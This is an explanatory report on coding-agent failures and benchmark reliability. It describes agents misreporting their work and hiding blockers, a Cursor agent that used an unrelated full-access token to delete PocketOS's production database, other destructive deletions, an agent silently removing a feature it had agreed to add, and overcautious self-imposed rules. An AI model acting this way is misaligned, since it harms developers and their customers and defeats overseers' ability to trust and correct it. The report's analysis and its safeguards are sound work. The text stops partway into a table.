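Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per 100 developer messages fell by about 0.8 each month on a straight-line fit. Better agents are the obvious explanation, but other changes could have contributed. Terminal sessions make up more of the later data, and they had about 5 episodes per 100 messages, compared with 13 in editors. Developers may also have checked less of the agents' work, and so complained less even if the agents made as many mistakes as before.

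Faulty code, wrong diagnoses and work beyond the request fell as a share of episodes, while broken constraints and inaccurate self-reports rose. Because the total was shrinking, a rising share doesn't necessarily mean more failures of that kind. If the overall rate per message halved while the share of broken constraints rose from 30% to 40%, broken constraints per message would still fall by a third.

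The evidence for the shift is stronger for broken constraints than for inaccurate self-reports. The share of broken constraints rose significantly in both editors and terminals, while the share of inaccurate self-reports rose significantly only in the combined data. The growing number of terminal sessions, where misreporting is more common, may therefore explain part of the rise in inaccurate self-reports.

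Tang and colleagues suggest that training could be responsible, since it is easier to reward a model for code that passes tests than to score whether it kept to the developer's constraints or described its work honestly. They can't test this with their data, because most of the logs don't identify the model. The explanation is plausible, though, and if it is right, agents could improve at programming faster than they become easier to supervise.

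### Errors that nobody noticed

Developers push back only on errors they notice. If an agent reports that all tests pass and the developer believes it, the session looks like a success in the logs, even if the feature breaks a month later. The study also leaves out errors that developers fixed without comment and sessions they abandoned. These omissions distort the share of each type of error as well as the total. People tend to complain when an agent ignores an instruction, but they may fix a small coding mistake themselves, so the true share of faulty code is probably higher than 17.8%.

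The total also depends heavily on what is counted. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 6,000 terminal sessions, in which users pushed back against the agent's output in 41% of turns. Their own method found about 5 episodes per 100 messages in terminal sessions. Part of the gap may arise because one episode can include several objections and the researchers discarded doubtful cases, but it is so large that neither figure is a good estimate of how often agents fail. The developers in the study also chose to publish their logs, so they are probably more enthusiastic about agents than most professionals.

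### False reports of completion

An inaccurate self-report often turns partial or unverified work into a claim of success. One episode in the study went like this:

1. A developer asked the agent to verify a task again, item by item, and to confirm that everything was complete and the feature worked.
2. The agent replied that it had reviewed the documentation checklist and the relevant code and had run checks. It concluded that 10 out of 10 tasks were in place and that the whole chain of functions was complete.
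3. The developer tried the feature by adding an extra IP address. The database returned an error, because it had no column called `extra_ips`.

Tang and colleagues couldn't determine the cause from the log. One common cause of this result is testing code that needs a new column against a fresh database built from the latest schema. The tests pass, but the application's own database still has the old schema. In that case, "10 out of 10" might accurately describe a checklist of code changes, but it would be false as a claim that the feature worked.

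The basic agent loop doesn't catch the mistake, because the harness doesn't compare the final message with the outputs of earlier commands. The developer can do this by checking the trajectory, which should contain, for each claim in the final report, a command that tested it and an output that supports it. Here the relevant test would have been to add an extra IP address in the running application. In 27.6% of misreporting episodes, the agent also broke an explicit constraint, sometimes while reporting that it had met it, so the constraints a developer set are a good place to start checking.

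An agent's report can also mislead by leaving something out. In November 2026 OpenAI found that its new GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. On two of the tests, however, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this under "Blocker Deception". If an agent can't find a file of customer records, invents sample records and reports that the import works, the developer has no reason to look for the missing file.

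In *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, Owen (2026) quotes the claim, from a headline on the news site The New Stack, that Astra is "twice as likely to hide coding failures". Owen points out that the headline doesn't give the comparison, so "twice as likely" could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%.

The harm depends on how many more failures escape the developer's check. In the earlier example with an 80% success rate, suppose the share of failures the developer misses rose from 10% to 20%. If a missed failure causes 10 hours of damage, the average gain per task falls only from 1.5 to 1.3 hours. If it causes 100 hours of damage, the average loss per task grows from 0.3 to 2.3 hours.

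OpenAI added instructions to the Codex harness that substantially reduce the omissions, but developers who use GPT-6.2 through another agent may not benefit from them. A standing instruction to list every missing file, failed command and skipped step in the final report is worth adding. Agents don't always follow prompt instructions, as the share of broken constraints shows, so the list should supplement a check of the work.

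### The deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations. On April 24, 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted its production database, the live one that its customers were using. Both sides published accounts: Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the founder of PocketOS, and Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, from Railway, the company that hosted the database. They agree on the main events:

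1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials.
2. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a storage disk on Railway. Nobody had asked for a deletion.
3. It looked for an API token, a key that lets a program send commands to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage its web domains, but it gave access to the whole account.
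4. It used the token to send Railway a single deletion request. The volume held the production database, and Railway deleted it immediately.

According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds. It happened on a Friday, and on Saturday morning customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

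The first missing safeguard was a token that worked only in staging, which would have stopped the deletion. Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project or environment, but concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious.

Neither Cursor nor Railway required a person to confirm the agent's deletion request. Cursor's ban on destructive version-control commands, unless the user asked for them, was only an instruction in the model's prompt. Railway's website delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the API the agent used had no delay.

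The deletion also removed the volume's backups, as Railway's documentation warned it would, and the newest other copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. Railway also keeps copies at another site for disasters. More than 30 hours after the deletion, it still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data, but it later recovered all of it. PocketOS therefore had a usable backup, but didn't know that on Saturday morning, when it needed the data.

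Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. The delay is probably the most valuable of these safeguards, because it still works if the token grants too much access, the model ignores its instructions and nobody reviews the command.

### Other destructive actions

Approval doesn't help much if the person who approves a change overlooks its consequences. Tang and colleagues describe a developer who wanted to add passwordless login to an application that kept its user accounts in Amazon's Cognito service. The agent edited the configuration for Terraform, a program that manages cloud resources. Terraform can't make certain changes to an existing resource, so it deletes the resource and creates a new one, which in this case destroyed the user data. After the developer complained, the agent prepared another change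 that would have deleted the accounts again. The developer then had to undo the code changes, restore what they could by hand, and tell the agent to stop implementing and only plan a safe recovery.

Terraform lists the resources a change will destroy before applying it. Either nobody had to approve the first change, or somebody approved it without noticing the deletion. One line of configuration would also have made Terraform refuse any plan that would destroy the accounts, which would have protected them from both changes.

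Coding agents have repeatedly confused production with test systems. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had done this and destroyed a database. The developer had given it unrestricted rights, and backups restored only part of the data.

Files on a developer's computer are also at risk. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported that Claude Code had allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to junctions, which are folders that point to other folders. Emptying a junction can delete files elsewhere on the disk.

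Hosting companies' built-in agents are not necessarily safer. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's agent holds all destructive operations for the user to review. But in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's forum, johanstivenrengifo writes that the agent, when asked to analyse a connection error, deleted the database and its disk, then set up an empty replacement. The user may have accepted the change without realising what it would delete, in which case the review step didn't make the danger clear enough.

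### The "sabotage" dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026, some users claimed that Claude was damaging their work on purpose. On November 24, Pietro Schirano, a former contract engineer for Anthropic, wrote on X that Claude models try to sabotage machine learning research "at every stage". According to Pearl, Schirano had built an add-on that handed Claude's work to other models, Astra or Neon. Many users in a Reddit thread reported similar experiences, and several suspected that Anthropic was hindering competitors.

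Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating platform Keeper AI, wrote that Claude had silently added rules to ignore users' skin-tone preferences and had "intentionally sabotaged" a model that estimated people's IQ. In the log Kozloski posted, the agent appears to have agreed to add a racial filter, then removed it without reporting the removal.

Anthropic's spokesperson, Edwin Wee Arbus, answered on November 27 that the company hadn't trained Claude to sabotage work. Arbus attributed some of the reports to "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it made for itself during a long task. Users can ask Claude to review and remove those rules, and Anthropic is working to reduce the problem in future models.

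This explanation is plausible because the model receives its own plans and notes again on every turn. Suppose an agent breaks a test and writes in its plan that it must not change the login page without approval. Hours later, the developer asks for a change to that page. The agent makes the change, then finds the rule in its plan and reverses the edit. Compaction can make this worse, because a summary may keep the rule but lose the fact that the agent wrote it.

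Even if overcaution explains the change, it doesn't explain why the agent didn't report it. If the agent had openly refused to build a racial filter, Kozloski could have argued with it or used another tool. An agent that silently removes a feature leaves the developer with a product that doesn't match its description. In the terms of Tang and colleagues' study, that is both a broken constraint and an inaccurate self-report, whatever the motive.

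The suspicion followed Anthropic's release of Fable 5 in June with hidden limits on its help with AI research. Anthropic soon replaced these with visible limits, but screenshots of the outdated system card circulated again in November. Fable 5.2 also has declared limits, which Anthropic set in training. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes Anthropic's launch announcement, according to which these limits cover skills such as improving the architecture of language models but not ordinary coding or traditional machine learning research. Breunig notes that Fable 5.2 does worse than the Chinese model GLM-5.3 on a benchmark of AI development. The declared limits could explain that result without any secret interference.

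Breunig had seen screenshots and hearsay, but no full trajectories or repeatable experiments. He explains that developers want agents to make decisions without constant questions, then see those decisions as initiative if they like them and as incompetence or sabotage if they don't. In Breunig's machine learning experiments, an offhand remark could lead Claude to change many variables at once without saying so. GPT and GLM models made similar mistakes, as did models with their safeguards removed, which is evidence against a cause specific to Anthropic. Breunig largely fixed the problem with written instructions to test one change at a time and freeze the other variables.

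Schirano and Crane had both asked the agent about its behaviour. Schirano reported that Claude would admit to a mistake, and Crane published the Cursor agent's long list of the rules it had broken as a confession "on the record". Breunig argues that such answers prove nothing, because a model will almost always apologise to an angry user, even after good work. If a model apologises equally often after sabotage, an honest mistake and no mistake, an apology doesn't make any of the three more likely.

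Asking the agent why it made a change can still be useful, because its answer may point to a forgotten remark hundreds of lines earlier, which the developer can then look up. But the evidence of what the agent did is in the trajectory, whatever the agent wrote afterwards. For PocketOS, the trajectory would show the search for a token and the deletion request. To test for sabotage, a developer could run the same job many times with and without the sensitive subject, keeping the difficulty the same, and have someone compare the changes without knowing which version produced them.

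## Benchmark scores, and how much they vary between identical runs

A developer has to run a job many times to learn how often an agent fails at it, and few are able to do that. Most instead rely on published benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. Companies often report benchmark scores to a tenth of a percentage point, but a score also depends on the quality of the tests, the machine the agent worked on, and chance.

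### From a resolved issue to a pass or fail

The best-known coding benchmark is SWE-bench, which dates from 2023. Each of its tasks comes from an issue that people have already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), explains how such an issue becomes a test of an agent. One task comes from Django, a web framework whose login code queried the database even when nobody had supplied a username. The scoring works like this:

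1. The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix.
2. The agent edits the code until it stops. Its changes form a patch.
3. The scoring program applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the agent has never seen. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. Here, such a test could attempt a login without a username and count the database queries.
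4. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the human fix. They catch regressions, such as a patch that breaks ordinary logins.
5. The agent passes the task only if every test in both sets passes.

A patch that fixes the bug but breaks one old test scores the same as no patch. Nobody reads the code, so a pass doesn't show whether the project's maintainers would merge it.

Many of the original tasks were unfair, with vague descriptions or tests that rejected correct fixes. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and in August 2024 it published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies were soon routinely reporting their scores on it when they released new models.

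### Why SWE-bench Verified lost its standing

On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that other companies do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found that 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had serious flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible for any model or person to solve.

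The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required a detail missing from the issue. In a task from the code checker pylint, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name chosen by the person who wrote the original fix. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour missing from the description. One pull request in the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three issues at once, and the benchmark described one of them but tested all three.

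The other problem was leaked solutions. The tasks, the projects and the human fixes are all public, so they can end up in a model's training data. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the issue didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added it around version 4.1.

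OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, for 15 turns each. All three reproduced some fixes or task descriptions. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini output the corrected rule for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change. GPT-5 could see the real fix and might have revealed it, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for hints and reviewed the examples it published by hand.

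OpenAI didn't estimate how many tasks each model remembers, but later scores are hard to explain without some leakage. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%. R&D World (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, lists a score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 in June. If Anthropic ran all 500 tasks, Fable 5 passed at least 57 of the 82. Some of those passes may be good guesses, since an agent can often infer a function's name from nearby code, and OpenAI's reviewers may have wrongly judged some tasks to be flawed. The score alone isn't enough to tell how many of the passes came from memory.

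OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a set of longer tasks from the data company Scale AI, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation on July 8, less than five months later. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI reviewers, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of those broken, while a panel of five engineers per task put the number at 249.

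Overly strict tests lower scores by rejecting correct patches, but weak tests raise them by accepting incomplete ones. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. Subtracting a fixed amount therefore can't correct a SWE-Bench Pro score.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to dislike the benchmark. According to R&D World, Fable 5 scored 80.0% on it and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. But others had reached similar conclusions. An outside audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable as written. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

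### The benchmarks that carry weight in late 2026

Artificial Analysis first replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE, a set of 113 problems in five programming languages. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes the problems as drawn from private codebases to avoid leaks. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* lists three other benchmarks for the current version of its Coding Agent Index, 2.1: FrontierCode-AA 2.0 (132 software engineering tasks), Terminal-Bench 4.1 (66 tasks in a terminal), and SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA (124 technical questions).

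FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, tests whether a model can complete difficult tasks to the standard of a high-quality production codebase, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Its scoring is more fine-grained than SWE-bench's. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index 方法论*, the Chinese version of the index's methodology, a patch that fails any blocking check scores 0, and any other patch scores between 70% and 100%. Terminal-Bench records only pass or fail.

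Terminal-Bench's maintainers now revise it continuously. For version 4.0, they fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, including two with public solutions and two that every latest-generation model solved in all five attempts. Removing such easy tasks lowers every agent's score, even though no agent has become worse.

Repairs to a benchmark can raise scores just as much. Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1 in May with changes to 28 tasks, and afterwards every task was solved by at least one agent. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports that Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored 12.1 points higher on the revised version than on the old one. Terminal-Bench scores are comparable only within the same version, and the maintainers now raise the first version number whenever agents have to repeat the tasks.

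### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

A benchmark score normally estimates pass@1, the average chance that a single run succeeds. Two related measures cover repeated runs. pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If runs are independent and an agent's chance of success on task $i$ is $p_i$, then over $N$ tasks

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^{\,k}$$

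If an agent always solves half of its tasks and has a 60% chance of solving each of the others, its pass@1 is (1 + 0.6)/2, or 0.80. The chance that three independent runs all succeed is 1 on the first half and 0.6³ = 0.216 on the second, so its pass^3 is 0.61. The chance that at least one of the three succeeds is 1 on the first half and 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936 on the second, so its pass@3 is 0.97.

Cubing the 80% average success rate gives 0.51, which is lower than this agent's pass^3 because its failures all fall on half of the tasks. The average of $p^k$ can't be smaller than the $k$-th power of the average $p$, and for $k$ above 1 the two are equal only when all tasks have the same chance of success. The table compares this agent with the two bug-fixing agents from the earlier discussion of consistency.

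| Agent | pass@1 | pass^3 | pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 80% of tasks | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Certain on half, 60% on the other half | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| 80% chance on every task | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

pass^k matters most for work that an agent repeats unattended, such as a nightly update. pass@k matters to a developer who can try again after a failure, but it describes a real gain only if the developer can tell which run succeeded. A high pass@3 is of little use if the check picks the wrong patch out of three.

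Researchers don't know the true $p_i$, so they estimate these measures from a limited number of runs. If an agent solved a task in 6 of 10 runs, there are 120 ways to choose three of those runs, and 20 of them contain only successes. The estimate of pass^3 is therefore 20/120, or 0.17. Cubing the success rate instead gives 0.6³ = 0.22, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average because it can count the same successful run more than once. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times for its index, which is enough to estimate pass^3 but not pass^5.

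*SWE-agent* (2024), the paper on one of the first open-source coding agents, reports six runs with GPT-4 that scored between 17.3% and 18.7% on a smaller version of SWE-bench. Despite the similar scores, the runs didn't all solve the same tasks. Together they solved 32.7% of the tasks, so a typical run solved only about 55% of those the agent solved at least once.

### Ten runs of the same agents

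In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation on a much larger scale. They combined three open-weight models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) with two harnesses (nano-agent and R2E-Gym) to make six agents. Each agent attempted all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks ten times at the temperature the model's developers recommend and ten times at temperature zero. That produced 60,000 trajectories.

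An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, for example, solved 28.8% of the tasks in one run and 32.4% in another. A company that ran each version of this agent once could report a gain of more than three points even if the new version were no better.

The standard deviation of an agent's score from run to run was 1.5 points in the median case. The number of runs per agent needed to detect a true difference of $\delta$ points, with an 80% chance of success at the 5% significance level, is approximately

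$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

If an agent's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between identical runs, detecting a 2-point difference between two agents takes 9 runs of each, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. Nine runs of two agents on 500 tasks add up to 9,000 attempts. Mehta's *Confident and Wrong* (2026) reports an average cost of $3.26 per attempt for Claude 4.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified. At that price, the comparison would cost about $29,000. A single run of each agent is usually enough to detect a 10-point difference.

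In repeated runs, success rates also varied widely between tasks. Devstral-2 in nano-agent solved 63.5% of tasks in an average run (pass@1), 76.2% in at least one of five runs (pass@5) and 49.1% in all five (pass^5), so its results were mixed on roughly a quarter of the benchmark. If it had a 63.5% chance of solving each task, it would solve only about 10% in all five runs. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym was much less dependable, solving 34.4% of tasks in an average run but only 15.5% in all five.

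These models are weaker than the ones most professionals use. Neither harness compacted its conversations, and compaction could add variation on long jobs. The spread may therefore be larger or smaller for current agents, but the calculation of how many runs a comparison needs still applies.

### Why temperature zero doesn't remove the variation

The temperature setting controls how strongly the random choice of each token is weighted towards the likely ones. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so two identical runs should produce identical text.

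In practice, the probabilities differ slightly between identical runs. Computers round the numbers they add, and the rounding error depends on the order of the additions. That order can change with the hardware, how the server divides the work between chips, and which other requests are in the same batch. The difference is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one ranks higher, as happened when Anthropic's servers mixed 16-bit and 32-bit numbers.

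One changed token can make two runs diverge, because the model computes the probabilities for each new token from everything already written. Bjarnason and colleagues give an example from Django, where the task was to let programmers loop directly over the pages of a `Paginator` object. At temperature zero, two runs of Qwen3-32B in nano-agent began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. The 94th differed, and one run planned to search for the class while the other planned to check the source code. The first run searched a single file and eventually inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

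For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, setting the temperature to zero made identical runs diverge later, but their scores varied as much as at the recommended temperature. Two runs typically diverged at the 5th token at the recommended temperature and at the 56th at temperature zero, still within the first 1% of the trajectory. Tools can add further differences, for instance when a command takes longer than usual and times out.

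Setting the temperature to zero can also make an agent worse. DeepSWE-preview's average score in nano-agent fell from 31.4% to 20.4%, although Devstral-2's didn't change significantly. A developer who uses this setting to get repeatable results could lose about a third of an agent's successes and still get results that vary between runs.

### The standard error of a pass rate

Run-to-run variation matters when the question is whether an update changed an agent's score on the same tasks. Someone choosing an agent for other work also needs to know how much the score depends on which tasks happen to be in the benchmark. With $N$ tasks and $m$ runs of each, the standard error of a pass rate is

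$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left[\operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}}{m}\right]}$$

The first term measures how much tasks differ in difficulty for the agent, and the second measures luck within each task. For the agent that always solves half of its tasks and has a 60% chance on each of the rest, the first term is 0.04 and the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.12. On a fixed set of 500 tasks, luck alone would give its single-run scores a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.12/500}$, or about 1.5 points, the same as the median standard deviation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured.

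Running each task more times reduces only the error that comes from variation between runs. On 100 tasks with five runs each, this agent's score has a standard error of 2.5 points, and even an unlimited number of runs would only reduce it to 2.0. Using the same 500 attempts on 500 different tasks would reduce it to 1.8, but pass^k could not be measured because it requires repeated runs of each task.

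A common mistake is to treat 500 attempts at 100 tasks as 500 independent results, which would also give 1.8 points here. The post *Terminal Bench leaderboard rankings* examined this problem on Terminal-Bench 2.0, using at least five attempts at each of its 89 tasks. Attempts at the same task tend to end the same way, and differences between tasks accounted for roughly 50–80% of the variation in results. Resampling whole tasks rather than single attempts accounts for this, and it doubled the width of the confidence intervals.

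With those intervals, 24 of the 25 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard did not differ significantly, so a one-place lead was almost never good evidence that one agent was better. Ranks 5 to 13 covered a range of only five points. The leaderboard was still informative, since about three-quarters of all 325 possible pairs differed significantly.

The current version, 4.1, has 66 tasks, fewer than the older version. A panel on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2025) lists the leaders on version 4.1 as Copilot Fusion with 71.2%, followed by Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 with 65.8% each. The 5.4-point lead amounts to between three and four tasks. If attempts at the same task are as correlated as they were on the older version, and each agent had five attempts per task, each score has a standard error of about 5 points. The lead could still be real, but the total scores aren't precise enough to establish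 that. A task-by-task comparison would be more precise because all the agents attempt the same tasks.

### The spread among 2026 models

*EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) measured how much scores vary between identical runs for newer models on longer work. An agent builds a web application and then extends it through nine further requests, keeping its earlier code and conversation. After each request, a second AI agent opens the application in a browser and runs a fixed list of tests. For each follow-up request, three tests cover the new feature, one covers its connection to an earlier feature, and one repeats an old test. There are 32 applications and 320 requests.

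The main score, called Grade, models a user who has a tolerance between 0 and 1 and abandons the application after the first request whose test score falls below it. Grade averages the results over all possible tolerances, so early failures lower it far more than late ones. An agent that scores 0.5 on the first of ten requests and 1 on the rest gets a Grade of 0.50, but if the 0.5 comes last, the Grade is 0.95.

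Nukrai and colleagues repeated the whole benchmark three times for seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Model | Average Grade | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.694 | 0.004 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.622 | 0.007 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.608 | 0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.607 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.488 | 0.032 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.377 | 0.014 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.277 | 0.043 |

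The model with the highest average score also varied least between runs, and the lowest-scoring model varied about ten times as much. The ranking of the models in between is less certain. The average scores of Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 differ by 0.001, far less than either model's scores vary between runs. The standard deviations are rough because each comes from three runs, and the usual small-sample correction would raise each by about a fifth. With that correction, and assuming normally distributed scores, Opus 4.8 would outscore GPT-5.6 Sol in about three of ten single-run comparisons, despite its lower average.

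Kimi K3, an open-weight model, scored 0.684 in its only run, and Nukrai and colleagues decline to rank it against Fable 5, which scored 0.694. Changing the judge made a larger difference than that gap. The browser tests used Sonnet 4.6 to decide whether a feature worked, and when a Qwen model judged instead, Fable 5's Grade fell to 0.582. The order of the models barely changed, so Grades from different judges are useful for ranking models but not for comparing score levels.

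Results on a single task can vary between runs as much as benchmark scores do. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested six pairings of agent and model on one machine-learning task, improving a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each pairing 52 times. When they compared three runs of one pairing with three runs of another, the pairing with the lower overall average came out ahead 28–44% of the time. Telling the pairings apart reliably would have taken about 39 to 113 runs of each.

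Keeping the best of three runs, and rejecting any that broke the task's rules on the use of data, reliably produced a better program than a single run. Only 10 of the 312 runs broke the rules, but they included the seven highest scores, so someone who kept the best result without checking for violations would probably have ended up with a program that cheated.

### The machine under the benchmark

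An agent on a benchmark installs packages, compiles programs and runs tests, so its score depends partly on the computer it runs on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores for the same Claude model and harness under six resource settings. The strictest limited each task to the memory and processor capacity in its specification and stopped any container (the task's isolated environment) that exceeded them. The loosest set no limits, and the agent scored 6 points higher under it than under the strictest, more than the gap between many neighbouring entries on leaderboards.

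Two effects produced this difference. With strict limits, 5.8% of tasks failed because of the infrastructure, for example when a brief peak in memory use made the system stop the container. Allowing three times the specified resources reduced that to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed, because most of those runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the extra resources allowed approaches that were otherwise impossible. In one task, which involved fitting a statistical model, some models first installed many Python packages. With tight limits, the container ran out of memory during the installation, before the agent had written any code. Other models wrote the mathematics from scratch with the standard library and needed far less memory.

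Both approaches are valid, and a developer with a powerful laptop may prefer the agent that installs the packages, but the score can't be interpreted without knowing the resource limits. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points across 227 tasks, each run ten times. Anthropic's engineers also saw pass rates change with the time of day, probably because the API responds more slowly under load, but they didn't measure this formally.

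Anthropic recommends scepticism about any lead of less than 3 points unless both agents ran with the same documented settings. This is a sensible rule of thumb, though on a benchmark with only 66 tasks even a larger lead can be due to chance. Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0 and gave every task an eight-hour time limit, which the leading models rarely reach, so differences in hardware should now affect its scores less.

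### The same wrong patch five times

Repeated runs measure how consistent an agent is, but an agent can be consistently wrong. Mehta, a researcher at the data company Snowflake, ran four models five times on each of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, all in the same minimal harness. The table shows how often each model submitted a patch, how often the patch passed the tests, and how many tasks the model failed in all five runs despite submitting a patch each time. Mehta calls this last pattern a "silent semantic failure" because the run ends normally and the patch looks plausible.

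| Model | Submitted | Passed | Tasks wrong on all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 |

Ranking the agents only by how often they finished would put GPT-5 first and Gemini last, although Gemini solved more tasks. GPT-5's 19 tasks, which account for 68% of its failed runs, would each score a perfect 1 on the consistency measure of Rabanser and colleagues.

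In one case, the astronomy library Astropy silently converted certain arrays to another type when a user added them to a table. The human fix deleted the four lines that did this. In each of five runs, Claude spent 30–50 steps on a patch that kept the conversion and added a warning that this behavior would change in future. GPT-5 made the same choice in about seven steps. All ten patches failed. For such tasks, running the agent again and taking the most common answer would only make a developer more confident in the wrong patch.

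The five wrong patches GPT-5 wrote for a task overlapped in text by an average of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, so Mehta overstates their similarity by calling them nearly identical. The baseline was the 0.01 overlap between patches for unrelated tasks, but any two attempts at the same bug would be more alike than that. The evidence supports the weaker claim that the agent repeatedly misread the task in the same way while writing somewhat different code.

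Some of the patches counted as wrong may have been acceptable. The study uses the benchmark's tests to judge patches, and OpenAI found serious flaws in at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so a random 50 would contain about eight flawed ones. Eight of Mehta's 50 tasks went unsolved by every model on every run. Mehta attributes this to issues whose obvious reading points away from the real fix, but a badly written task would also fit that description. In the Astropy case, a maintainer might have accepted the patch, because many projects add a warning before removing a feature. Still, flawed tasks are unlikely to explain most of the results, since Claude was consistently wrong on 7 tasks and GPT-5 on 19 from the same set.

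Mehta also tried to prevent the misreadings with extra instructions. Asking GPT-5 to explain the bug and its plan before editing raised its pass rate only from 44.4% to 46.0%, and asking it to write a failing test first gave 44.0%. The first instruction didn't improve Claude's rate. Switching models may help more, since 16 of the tasks trapped only one of the four. Current products may do better than these results, because they use newer models and the test harness was deliberately simple.

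In a final experiment, Mehta applied the correct fix before the agent started and then gave it the original bug report, so the right response was to do nothing. Across ten tasks with five runs each, every model edited the correct code in 60–90% of runs. Only GPT-5 regularly left the code alone, in 40% of runs. Developers who hand an agent an old bug report should first confirm that the bug still exists.

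## Lab agents compared with open-source agents

An agent's benchmark score measures one model in one harness, so it can't show by itself whether open-source agents fail more often than the labs' agents. The harness's source code may or may not be published, and the model may be proprietary or open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run it. All four combinations are in use.

| | Proprietary model | Open-weight model |
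|---|---|---|
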